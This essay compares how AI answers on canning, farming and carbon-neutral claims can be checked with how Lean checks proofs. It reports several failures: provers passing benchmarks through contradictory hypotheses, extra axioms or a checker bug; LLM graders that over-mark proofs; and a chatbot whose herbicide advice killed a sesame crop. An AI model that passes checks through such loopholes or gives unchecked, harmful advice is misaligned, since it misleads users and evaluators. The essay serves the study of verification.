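# Checking AI answers where no formal proof exists: cooking, farming and sustainability claims compared with mathematics

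## What it means to check an answer, and why some answers are easy to check

Checking a language model's answer means deciding whether it is correct. Developers do this to train and compare models, and users sometimes do it before acting on an answer. In mathematics, a computer can do much of the work. If the author writes a proof in a strict formal notation, a small program can test every step. No comparable program exists for a recipe, advice on how much fertiliser to spread, or a claim that a product is "carbon neutral". Cooks, farmers and shoppers still act on such answers, and developers still have to evaluate them.

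The ground truth is the correct answer, or the state of the world, against which someone grades an answer. A verifier is any procedure, human or machine, that takes an answer and returns a verdict on whether, or how far, it is correct. A sudoku app contains a verifier, and a food scientist who tests a jar for toxin acts as one. The verdict can differ from the truth. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training models with imperfect checks, uses separate terms for the two. A proposed solution y to a problem x has a true correctness r\*(x, y), equal to 0 or 1, which is hidden during training, and a reward, which is visible during training. The paper is about checks that can catch an error but cannot certify that an answer is right. For example, checking whether a canning recipe includes acid can catch a recipe that leaves it out, but a recipe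 that passes may still contain other errors.

Finding an answer and checking it can take very different amounts of work. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other proposals take much longer to check than to make. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years of research.

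### Three cases

In the first case, someone asks a language model how to can tomatoes at home. The danger is botulism, a paralysing illness caused by a toxin that the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* produces in sealed, low-acid food. Tomatoes have a pH of 4.5 to 4.8, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, and the cut-off for treating a food as high-acid is 4.6, so some tomatoes are not acidic enough. The answer therefore has to get both the added acid and the heating time right. In July 2026 a food safety specialist quoted in Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026) warned home canners that AI-generated information looks reliable but may not be safe.

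A farmer might ask an AI which herbicide to spray on a weed and how much nitrogen fertiliser to put on the crop. The herbicide answer can be partly checked against the product's label, which lists the crops and doses the regulator approved. The nitrogen answer is harder to check because the best rate depends on the soil, last year's crop and rain that has not fallen yet.

In the last case, a buyer asks a model whether a product labelled "carbon neutral" really is. Such a claim usually rests on an estimate of the greenhouse gases the product causes, and on carbon credits, which are payments for cutting or absorbing the same amount of gas elsewhere.

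### Wei's five conditions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. He goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

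He breaks "easy to verify" into five conditions. There is an objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Checking is fast and takes only seconds. It scales, so many solutions can be checked at once. It has low noise, meaning that the verdict closely matches the solution's real quality. The reward is continuous, so a verifier can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. The table applies these conditions to two formal tasks and three practical ones.

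| | Objective truth | Speed | Many at once | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes, the rules fix it | Under a second by computer | Yes | Yes | No, solved or not |
| Formal proof | Yes, for the statement as written | Usually seconds to minutes | Yes | Yes | No, it passes or fails |
| Cake | In part: people agree on raw and burnt, less on too sweet | An hour or two | As many as the ovens and tasters allow | Ovens, flour and tasters vary | Yes, tasters can give marks |
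| Nitrogen rate | Only after the farmer picks an aim, such as yield, profit or clean groundwater | One growing season | As many as there are plots | Poor: weather and soil move the yield too | Yes, in tonnes or money |
| "Carbon neutral" | No, the definition is in dispute | Days for the paperwork, years for the credits | The paperwork, yes | Poor: much of the figure is an estimate | Tonnes are graded, the label is yes or no |

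The last column, on graded rewards, favors cooking and farming over mathematics. A harvest is measured in tonnes and a cake can be scored out of ten, while a proof with one bad step fails. Wei does not see this as a serious problem, because most popular AI benchmarks also lack graded rewards, and their makers get a graded score by averaging over many pass-or-fail problems. The first four conditions are therefore the ones that make mathematical answers easier to check than claims about cooking or farming.

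Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a shorter list of conditions: the AI must be able to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. A baker can try again the same day, but a farmer who used the wrong rate in April has to wait until next spring, when the weather will be different.

For physical tasks, a lot depends on who or what supplies the verdict. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that this choice determines a verifier's cost, how often anyone can consult it, and how much its score can prove. The same goes for the cake. A thermometer pushed into the middle is cheap and settles whether the cake has cooked through. Judging whether the cake is good takes tasters, who cost more and can try only a limited number of slices.

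Noise deserves a closer look, because a simple model puts a price on it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, consider a system that produces N candidate answers and keeps the one that its verifier scores highest. Call the verifier's score P and the true quality G, put both on the same standard scale, assume that they follow a joint normal distribution, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

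G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is random variation that has nothing to do with the scores. Choosing the highest P leaves Z at its average, which is zero. The expected quality of the winner is therefore ρ times its expected score, and a verifier with ρ = 0.5 delivers half the gain of a perfect one, however many candidates it sorts through.

Real verifiers can deliver much less than half the gain. Reddy and Karmakar also ran an experiment in which the task was to recover a hidden four-step program built from six arithmetic operations. A candidate's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. One verifier ran each candidate. The other was a statistical model that used only surface features, such as which operations appeared and in what pairs. A single random candidate had an average quality of 0.079. With 2,048 candidates to choose from, the verifier that ran the programs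 chose ones with a quality of 0.831. The surface verifier's choices improved until there were about 512 candidates and then got worse, ending at 0.104, barely better than a random pick, while the scores it gave them kept rising. This happens because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad candidate that the verifier overrates. In a larger replication, quality levelled off instead of collapsing, so the size of the damage depends on the domain. These are toy programs, and the numbers should not be applied to recipes, but the same mechanism requires only a verifier that scores answers by how they look and a system that makes many attempts.

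*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and whether the system can pass without having established the claim. Formal proof ranks highest on both criteria, and a language model that grades its own output ranks lowest.

Training is still possible where Wei's conditions fail. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on mathematics and on open-ended prompts, using either a verifier or a reward model, which predicts how good people will find an answer, to score the answers. Training on chat prompts with the reward model did nearly as well on mathematics and code as training on mathematics with a verifier. For open-ended answers, the reward model was necessary, and training with a verifier reached a plateau whatever the prompts. These results qualify Wei's law as a claim about training,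 but they are weaker evidence about truth. Judges measured the improvement on open-ended tasks, and they can rate an answer about fertiliser more highly even if it is no better for the field.

### Five obstacles

The practical rows of the table fall short for different reasons, and a remedy for one does little for another.

An answer is harder to check when the question leaves out context. NC State Extension's *Preserving Tomatoes Recipes from NCHFP* (2015) gives boiling-water times for hot-packed crushed tomatoes. Pint jars need 35 minutes up to 1,000 feet above sea level and 50 minutes above 6,000 feet, because water boils at a lower temperature higher up. Quart jars need 45 and 60 minutes. "Boil the jars for 35 minutes" is therefore correct for a cook with pints on the coast but 25 minutes short for a cook with quarts above 6,000 feet. A completed sudoku contains everything needed to check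 it, but to check this answer the grader has to find out the altitude and jar size, or else grade the answer on whether it asked for them.

Answers are also hard to check when outcomes are slow and noisy, as they are in home canning. Weisskirch (2026), in *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right*, responds to the defence that somebody's grandmother did it this way for fifty years and nobody died. The United States had a median of 19 laboratory-confirmed cases of foodborne botulism a year between 2001 and 2017, so almost any method will look safe in a single kitchen. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad method leaves toxin in one jar in a thousand. A family that eats twenty jars a year for fifty years has opened a thousand jars, and the chance that none of them contained toxin is about 37 per cent. CDC, the US public health agency, warns in its guidance *Home-Canned Foods* that nobody can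 see, smell or taste the toxin, so inspecting the jars more closely does not help. Weisskirch adds that family stories leave out the jars people threw away and the illnesses nobody traced to a jar.

Sometimes a question has several acceptable answers, which causes problems if the grader checks by comparing each answer with a model answer. To acidify a quart of tomatoes, Bunning, Shackelton and Kendall (2023) allow two tablespoons of bottled lemon juice, half a teaspoon of citric acid, or four tablespoons of vinegar at 5 per cent acidity. If the answer key lists only lemon juice, the grader will fail two good answers. Loosening the key to "two tablespoons of something sour" would let the grader pass a quart with half the vinegar it needs. Many theorems also have more than one proof, but this causes no difficulty because the checker tests whether each step follows and never compares the proof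 with a model answer.

Checking a carbon credit partly depends on knowing what would have happened without it. Say a company offsets its emissions by paying a landowner to leave a forest standing. A satellite can confirm that the trees are there, but the credit is worth something only if the landowner would otherwise have cut them down. Satellite images can't show that, and there is no second copy of the forest, without the payment, to compare. A farmer who wants to know how much nitrogen added to the yield has a milder form of the same problem, but can leave a strip of the field unfertilised and compare.

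Finally, the words in a claim may have no agreed definition. Two electric kettles might both be called "carbon neutral" even though one maker counted only the emissions from its factory and the other also counted ten years of electricity for boiling water. Even with perfect measurements, a grader could not judge both claims by one standard without first deciding what the phrase covers, and carbon accountants disagree about that.

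Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the research beforehand. For example, marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key. Canning tables do the same job. Laboratories did the slow work once, and now a cook who knows her altitude and jar size can check a processing time in a minute. Preparation therefore works well when outcomes are slow to appear, and also when there are many good answers, if the key lists them all. It helps much less in the forest example, because it doesn't supply the missing observation. In the kettle example, it doesn't help at all until someone decides which definition to use, and research can't settle that.

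### Is checking easier than finding?

Much of the hope for supervising AI rests on the rule of thumb that checking work is easier than doing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth thinks that people get this rule from a biased sample. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. Wentworth argues that this supports the rule only for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

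His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy, because a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it stops, so checking answers to this task is impossible in general.

Commenters on the post objected that the contest is unfair, because the one-line program is also easy to check and the task is impossible only when the checker must handle anything that anyone might submit. A better example from the same discussion is a number made by multiplying two large primes. Such a number is quick to produce, but confirming that a given number is of this kind may require finding its factors, which is very hard. Checking becomes quick if the person who made the number supplies the two primes, so a checker can ask to see the working.

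She can also refuse to judge hard cases. In one commenter's example, she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.0000001 inches. She doesn't need a better ruler, because she can send it back and ask for a taller pile. On this view, a verifier only has to recognise some good answers. It may reject everything unclear, including a few answers that were fine.

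This works well for a careful home canner because she can wait and knows what a clear answer looks like. If a model offers her a recipe with an unfamiliar thickener and an odd processing time, she can reject it without establishing whether it is safe. She can then ask for a published, tested process for pint jars at her altitude and compare the reply with the source. CDC gives much the same advice about the jars: "If in doubt, throw it out!" Some good food is thrown away, but that mistake does little harm.

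The policy of sending back doubtful answers breaks down quickly when the decision can't wait. A farmer with young weeds and two dry days before the rain has to decide whether to spray. Sending back an answer means not spraying for now, so the weeds keep growing, and after a few rounds the best time to spray has passed.

Failure to meet the other requirement is harder to notice. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by Wentworth, compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom he takes to believe that checking is generally easy. Wentworth claims that most of the things in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he did not notice when he bought them because he did not know what to pay attention to. In the comments he describes a sore neck that he eventually traced to the position of his chair, desk and screen, although nothing about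 the desk had seemed unclear when he sat down. A cook who has never heard that altitude matters is in the same position when she reads "boil the jars for 35 minutes". The instruction seems clear and complete to her, so she has no reason to ask for clarification. A shopper may find the claim "carbon neutral" even clearer than the cook finds her instruction.

One reply to Wentworth is that hidden flaws in a refrigerator don't refute the claim that checking is easier than making, unless building a better refrigerator is easier than spotting the flaws. This is a fair point about relative effort. Comparing a recipe with a canning table is certainly less work than running the laboratory tests behind the table. But that doesn't help a cook who doesn't know she should look at the table, and this problem matters more to someone about to act on an answer.

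Rejecting doubtful answers also gives little protection once a system has selected its answers because they pass the check. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, the surface verifier gave its highest scores to poor programs, so a rule that rejected low scores would have let those programs through.

A second reviewer helps with some of this. In the thread under Wentworth's first post, one participant argues that a security hole in software is extremely hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Another person or model could likewise tell the cook that her recipe ignores altitude, and she could confirm it in a minute. A different participant replies that confirming one fault after another never shows that none are left. The error-catching checks described earlier have this limit, which applies to people as much as to software.

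The participants did not settle how often answers that look clear hide serious faults. One side points out that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen many is weak evidence. The other side suggests looking at cases where the truth comes out independently, such as when an attacker breaks into a program that reviewers had called secure. Canning allows that kind of test, because a laboratory can establish whether a process prevents the toxin, whatever anyone thought of the recipe. "Carbon neutral" claims cannot yet be tested this way, because the people who would run the test have not agreed on what would count as passing.

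## What a checked proof settles in mathematics and what it leaves to judgement

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a proof. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, can use any amount of automation to find the proof. A small program called the kernel then performs a formal check, which tests whether every step follows from the definitions and assumptions under Lean's rules. An author who can't yet fill a gap types "sorry" there, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

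*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why formal proofs are easy to check. Each step has exactly one meaning, and the proof is divided into self-contained pieces with stated premises and conclusions. The checker can therefore take one piece at a time, and an error stays confined to the piece where it occurs. Proofs in ordinary English often lack both properties. The writer skips steps that seem obvious, and a reader on page 20 may have to remember an assumption from page 3.

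The kernel's verdict is very reliable, but it covers only the statement that somebody typed into Lean.

### From a problem to a score

Developers compare AI provers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace a benchmark problem through five steps. The problem first appears informally in a textbook or an olympiad paper. Someone translates it into a formal statement, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and a script counts the passes and reports a score. The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to check the informal problem, the translation and the scoring in some other way.

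Sometimes the informal problem is itself wrong, so even a faithful translation into Lean is false. ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks in the audit, gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. For n = 1 the formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The formula has x and u swapped. The correct version, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, gives x = 1 and y = 4 for n = 1, and both sides equal 16.

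According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, most defects arise in translating a claim into a formal statement. Fidelity means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original claim. A formula that looks right on paper can have a different meaning in Lean. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, and 2 / 0 also equals 0 because every division has to return a value. In an earlier version of one problem from CombiBench, another of the benchmarks, the hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could pass without doing any combinatorics.

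The proof also has to reach the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the "apply?" command could make a proof look successful when the kernel had never properly checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, are another loophole. If a file contains the desired conclusion as an axiom, a prover can cite it and finish in one line. Evaluators can guard against this by listing the axioms each proof relies on, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker, comparator, that allows only a conservative set of axioms.

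The audit ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases the software certified the fault, for example by finding numbers that make the supposed theorem false. The other findings are warnings that a person has to review. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so dividing these counts by the number of problems would not give an error rate. The faults distort scores in both directions, since a model loses marks for failing to prove a false statement and gains them for proving a vacuous one.

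### Three versions of one theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap*, a workshop paper by Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), shows how small a change in meaning can be. Its example is the extreme value theorem, stated in English as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A continuous function has no jumps. On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its edges, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends. If the function gives the height of a footpath at each point, the theorem means that some point on the path is at least as high as all the others.

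The table gives three translations into Lean, written here in words. K is the set and f is the function.

| | Assumptions | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty; f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, and faithful to the English |
| B | K is compact; f is continuous on K | Same as A | False |
| C | Same as A | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, but trivial |

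Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. B is false because the empty set is compact but has no highest point, since it has no points. In C the translator has swapped "there is" and "for every". C means only that for each point on the path there is a point at least as high, and anyone can prove this by picking the same point. C holds for any set and any function, continuous or not.

The problem with B will probably be noticed, because every attempt to prove it fails and somebody may ask why. C is more dangerous because a prover succeeds and the kernel accepts the proof, which is a correct proof of C. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the English one to notice that C does not state the extreme value theorem.

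That person also needs to know how mathematicians talk. The English sentence omits the condition that the set must be non-empty, because mathematicians take it for granted. B is therefore the more literal translation, and a reviewer who compared it with the English word by word would have approved it.

Mohammad and Sheikh report a pilot study in which 19 per cent of an AI translator's formal statements for graduate-level analysis had drifted in meaning in at least one way. People labelled the faults in a random sample of 400 outputs. Two experts also independently judged whether the meaning had changed in a separate set of 384 machine translations, where the translator's rate of drift was 19.4 per cent. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures describe raw output from an AI translator and do not measure how many published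 Lean theorems are unfaithful.

Reviewers can also misjudge a difference after they find it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the requirement that a space be finite-dimensional, a condition they call essential. The Lean version is still true without it, because every subspace has a complement in infinite dimensions too, and the result follows from that.

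Mohammad and Sheikh have tried to automate the comparison. They treat two statements as having the same meaning if each follows from the other. A language model reads the English sentence and writes test statements that should or should not follow from it, and Lean then tries to determine whether they follow from the formal version. Their definition makes A and C, the statements in their own example, equivalent. Both are provable, and in ordinary logic any two provable statements imply each other, because a proof of "if C, then A" can simply prove A without using C. In practice the software can still separate them, since it limits Lean to 30 seconds and a few simple methods for each test, which is enough to find easy implications but not hard ones.

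Even so, in their experiments the method caught 89.6 per cent of the changes they had deliberately made to statements, with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. A language model that compared the two versions directly caught 63.3 per cent at the same false alarm rate, and flagging whatever Lean could not prove caught 41.2 per cent. They recommend using the software to decide which statements experts should read first, but warn against using it to replace the experts.

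### Short statements and long definitions

The amount of reading depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. AI agents helped produce a Lean proof of it in 2026. The proof is enormous, but the statement involves only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so a reader can inspect it quickly.

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) contrasts this with a theorem from advanced algebra that Guu's project formalized in Lean. The formal statement is three lines long, but the names in it, such as "MonsterGroup", are defined in two large libraries. To know what the theorem means, a reader has to inspect those definitions or trust the people who maintain them.

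Guu illustrates the risk with an imaginary library that defines "IsPrime" to mean "prime and greater than 3". In that library, one can correctly prove that every number satisfying "IsPrime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Anyone who takes the name literally will conclude that this holds for all primes, which is false for 2 and 3. A milder mismatch occurs in one of the real libraries, where a formal result related to a conjecture by the mathematicians Conway and Norton states that suitable groups exist but, as Guu points out, doesn't identify them with the particular groups that Conway and Norton specified.

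Definitions also change as libraries develop. Guu's project had to move one of the two libraries to newer versions of Lean and Lean's main mathematical library before connecting them. A successful rebuild shows that the proofs still follow from the definitions, but the definitions may have changed. Guu therefore expects mathematicians to rely on trusted maintainers, much as they now rely on referees.

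People who build benchmarks already limit how much they review by hand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*, compiled all 76 of their tasks in Lean. They compared the formal statement with the intended mathematics by hand only where they thought a mistranslation was especially likely, so they don't claim to know what share of the 76 statements are faithful.

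It helps to settle the formal statement before anyone has an answer, because then it can't be adjusted to fit the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. He had found it with the help of a language model. Within hours, others had confirmed it in the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle, using a formal version of the conjecture that was already on record.

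### Proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs are never written in Lean. Barkallah and colleagues note that translating research mathematics into a formal language can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance, and that formal libraries lack many of the necessary definitions. Somebody has to read these proofs to check them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

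Competition proofs can be used to measure how well readers do this. Olympiad markers usually score a proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, which might give one point for setting up the problem and two for each of three later steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale in ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems with 435 solutions by three AI models. Five experts with strong competition records marked the solutions. A language model had drafted the marking schemes, and the experts judged about 85 per cent of them to be reasonable and of high quality. The experts could depart from a scheme when a solution took a different but valid route.

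Forty-one per cent of the solutions were marked by more than one expert, and in 87.5 per cent of those cases the scores were within one point of each other. The experts settled the remaining differences by discussion. Ma and colleagues then tried many ways of marking with a language model. Their best version, ProofGrader, read a reference solution and the marking scheme, marked each proof several times and combined the scores. Its average error against the experts' scores was 0.926 points.

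The models marked proofs much more accurately with a marking scheme. With only general instructions, OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average and tended to give marks that were too high. With the scheme and a reference solution, its error fell to 0.96 and it no longer tended to mark too high. For DeepSeek-R1, a reference solution alone hardly helped, while a marking scheme alone cut the error from 2.84 to 1.30. At least for this model, having one correct proof is evidently not enough to judge how much a gap in a different proof matters.

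An average error of just under a point is good enough for some purposes. Ma and colleagues used ProofGrader to pick the best of 16 attempts at each problem, and experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 points. Picks by a simple right-or-wrong grader averaged 2.48, and the best possible picks would have averaged 4.62. But one point can separate a complete proof from one with a hole in it, so someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a more accurate grade.

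Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on mistakes whose location they knew. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors that should cost a certain number of points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 flawed solutions, which two annotators marked independently. The study measures agreement by quadratic weighted kappa,

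κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen if their scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squares, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Agreement between the two annotators reached 0.76. They gave exactly the same score to 58 per cent of the solutions and came within a point on 85 per cent. The 20 models in the study stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues take 0.70 from research on educational testing as a minimum for automated scoring. When the models had only the problem and the solution, none did better than 0.53. This condition is closer to reading a new proof, because no marking scheme exists for a theorem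 that nobody has proved before.

With the same instructions, Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was a little too strict. Taking the most common of 16 scores helped only slightly, partly because the researchers chose a setting that makes repeated attempts similar. The test covers only six problems and uses planted errors, so it gives a rough picture of the gap between models and experts, which newer models may well narrow.

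Barkallah and colleagues try to give ordinary proofs some of the structure that makes formal ones easy to check. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of short blocks, each with its premises and conclusion, and then checks the blocks separately. They tested this on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' own authors had later corrected. Checking block by block found more of these errors than having a model read the whole paper at once, and raised fewer false alarms. However, the rewriting brings back the problem of fidelity, because the model can repair or damage the argument. An optional step compares the new version with the original, but another language model carries it out.

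### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without one could contain errors.

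When a result has a Lean proof, a reader can leave the individual steps to the kernel and concentrate on the formal statement, its definitions and its axioms, rather than having to follow the whole argument. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The kernel catches this kind of mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some of those changes repaired proofs, but others corrected statements or clarified hypotheses, and a kernel check can't detect that a theorem should have been stated differently.

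Others have struggled to read the manuscripts. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays Melissa Lee's account in The Conversation. A senior colleague of hers looked up the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. Lee asked the chatbot GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more spectacular results, and it called the proof a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the proof, because the models in Ospanov and colleagues' study graded proofs poorly without a marking scheme.

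The most famous claims remain unsettled, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

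A complete set of Lean proofs would remove some of this work. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, all with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This rules out gaps that the author marked, but a reader still has to look for extra axioms and compare the statements with the problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of poor academic practice over that release, a complaint that no proof checker can decide.

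A checked proof also doesn't show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Lean could have confirmed every one of those proofs, but it doesn't check whether a proof has already been published. Porto has built software that searches for earlier versions of a theorem, but it can search only its own indexes, and their coverage of older literature is patchy.

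### Why the same method does not carry over

Readers of a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only have to agree that one short statement expresses the theorem correctly. They can ignore the thousands of lines of proof because each line follows from definitions and rules, and none depends on a measurement.

To prove in Lean that a tomato canning recipe is safe, someone would first have to define "safe", perhaps as a very low probability of toxin in the jar. The proof would then need facts about how acidic the tomatoes are after the cook adds lemon juice, how heat moves through a jar of crushed tomatoes, and how the bacteria behave at that acidity. Lean can't derive these facts from definitions, so the author would have to enter them as axioms. Lean's kernel could confirm that safety follows from the axioms, but if one of the numbers in them were wrong, the proof would still pass and the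 jar could still be dangerous. In a mathematics benchmark, an axiom like this would be a loophole that the evaluator could close, but a proof about canning tomatoes needs such axioms.

The farmer's question has the same structure. A computer can easily check that a herbicide dose is below the maximum on the label, or that 120 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare comes to 1,200 kilograms for a ten-hectare field. It can't use those numbers to check whether the farmer has identified the weed correctly, or whether the crop will use the nitrogen before rain washes it away. Someone has to judge the identification, the soil test and the forecast separately, and an error in any of them can make the advice wrong.

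For the "carbon neutral" product, the formal part could be a single subtraction. If the maker reports 500 tonnes of emissions and has bought credits for 500 tonnes, Lean can prove that the difference is zero. The buyer still has to judge whether to trust both figures.

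## Splitting an answer into claims and checking them against written sources

Most practical answers mix parts that a computer can check with parts that it can't, so a grader can split the answer into atomic claims, the smallest parts that can be right or wrong by themselves, and check each separately.

The grader first lists the claims and marks the ones that would do harm if they were wrong, because those need the most careful check. Each claim is then assigned to one of five methods. Arithmetic settles totals and unit conversions. A binding text, which has its authority from a law or a regulator, settles what the user may do. Pesticide labels are binding texts, and a law on environmental claims can serve as one for a "carbon neutral" product. If no such text exists, the grader can compare the claim with a reference answer written or approved by experts. Other claims need an outcome test,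 in which someone follows the advice and measures what happens. The rest are matters of judgement, such as whether a cleaner field is worth the price of another spray.

### A plan for spraying sesame

On 10 July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu in Chuzhou, eastern China, asked a chatbot how to kill the weeds and insects in his sesame. It recommended two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. Wu sprayed them on 150 mu (about 10 hectares), and by the next day the seedlings were dying, according to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

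The table splits such a plan into claims. The products, the mixture and the drone come from news reports of the case, while the dose and the last two claims are additions to complete the example.

| Claim | Harm if wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Haloxyfop-P-methyl is suitable for sesame | Dead crop | Binding text: the crops on its label |
| Fomesafen is suitable for sesame | Dead crop | Binding text: the crops on its label |
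| A drone can spray both herbicides over the whole field | Dead crop, damage to neighbouring fields | Binding text: the methods on the labels |
| The haloxyfop dose is 50 ml per mu | Damaged crop or surviving weeds | Binding text: the dose on the label |
| 150 mu therefore needs 7.5 litres | Damaged crop or surviving weeds | Arithmetic: 50 × 150 = 7,500 ml |
| All four products can go in one tank | Possible crop damage | Binding text if the labels cover the mixture, otherwise an outcome test on a small strip |
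| Weeds do most damage in sesame's first weeks | Little | Reference answer from local agronomists |
| Killing the weeds is worth the price of the spray | Little | Judgement by the farmer |

The claim about fomesafen was wrong, and checking the label would have exposed the mistake. According to Talent24h's *Un agricultor pierde 10 hectáreas de sésamo* (2026), China's official pesticide label database lists fomesafen for broadleaf weeds in soybean fields, and the entry includes a warning about sensitive crops. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant. IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice* puts the farmer's loss at $22,200.

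The chatbot displayed a warning in small print above the conversation that its output might contain errors and needed checking, but Wu said he had never noticed it. Such a warning also doesn't help users decide what to check, whereas the table lists three or four label entries to look up before filling the tank.

A reader needs the herbicides' correct names to look them up. IBTimes UK calls them "flupyrimethalin" and "flusulfasulfaether", apparently literal translations from the Chinese. Neither is the usual English name, so searching a label database for them would probably return nothing.

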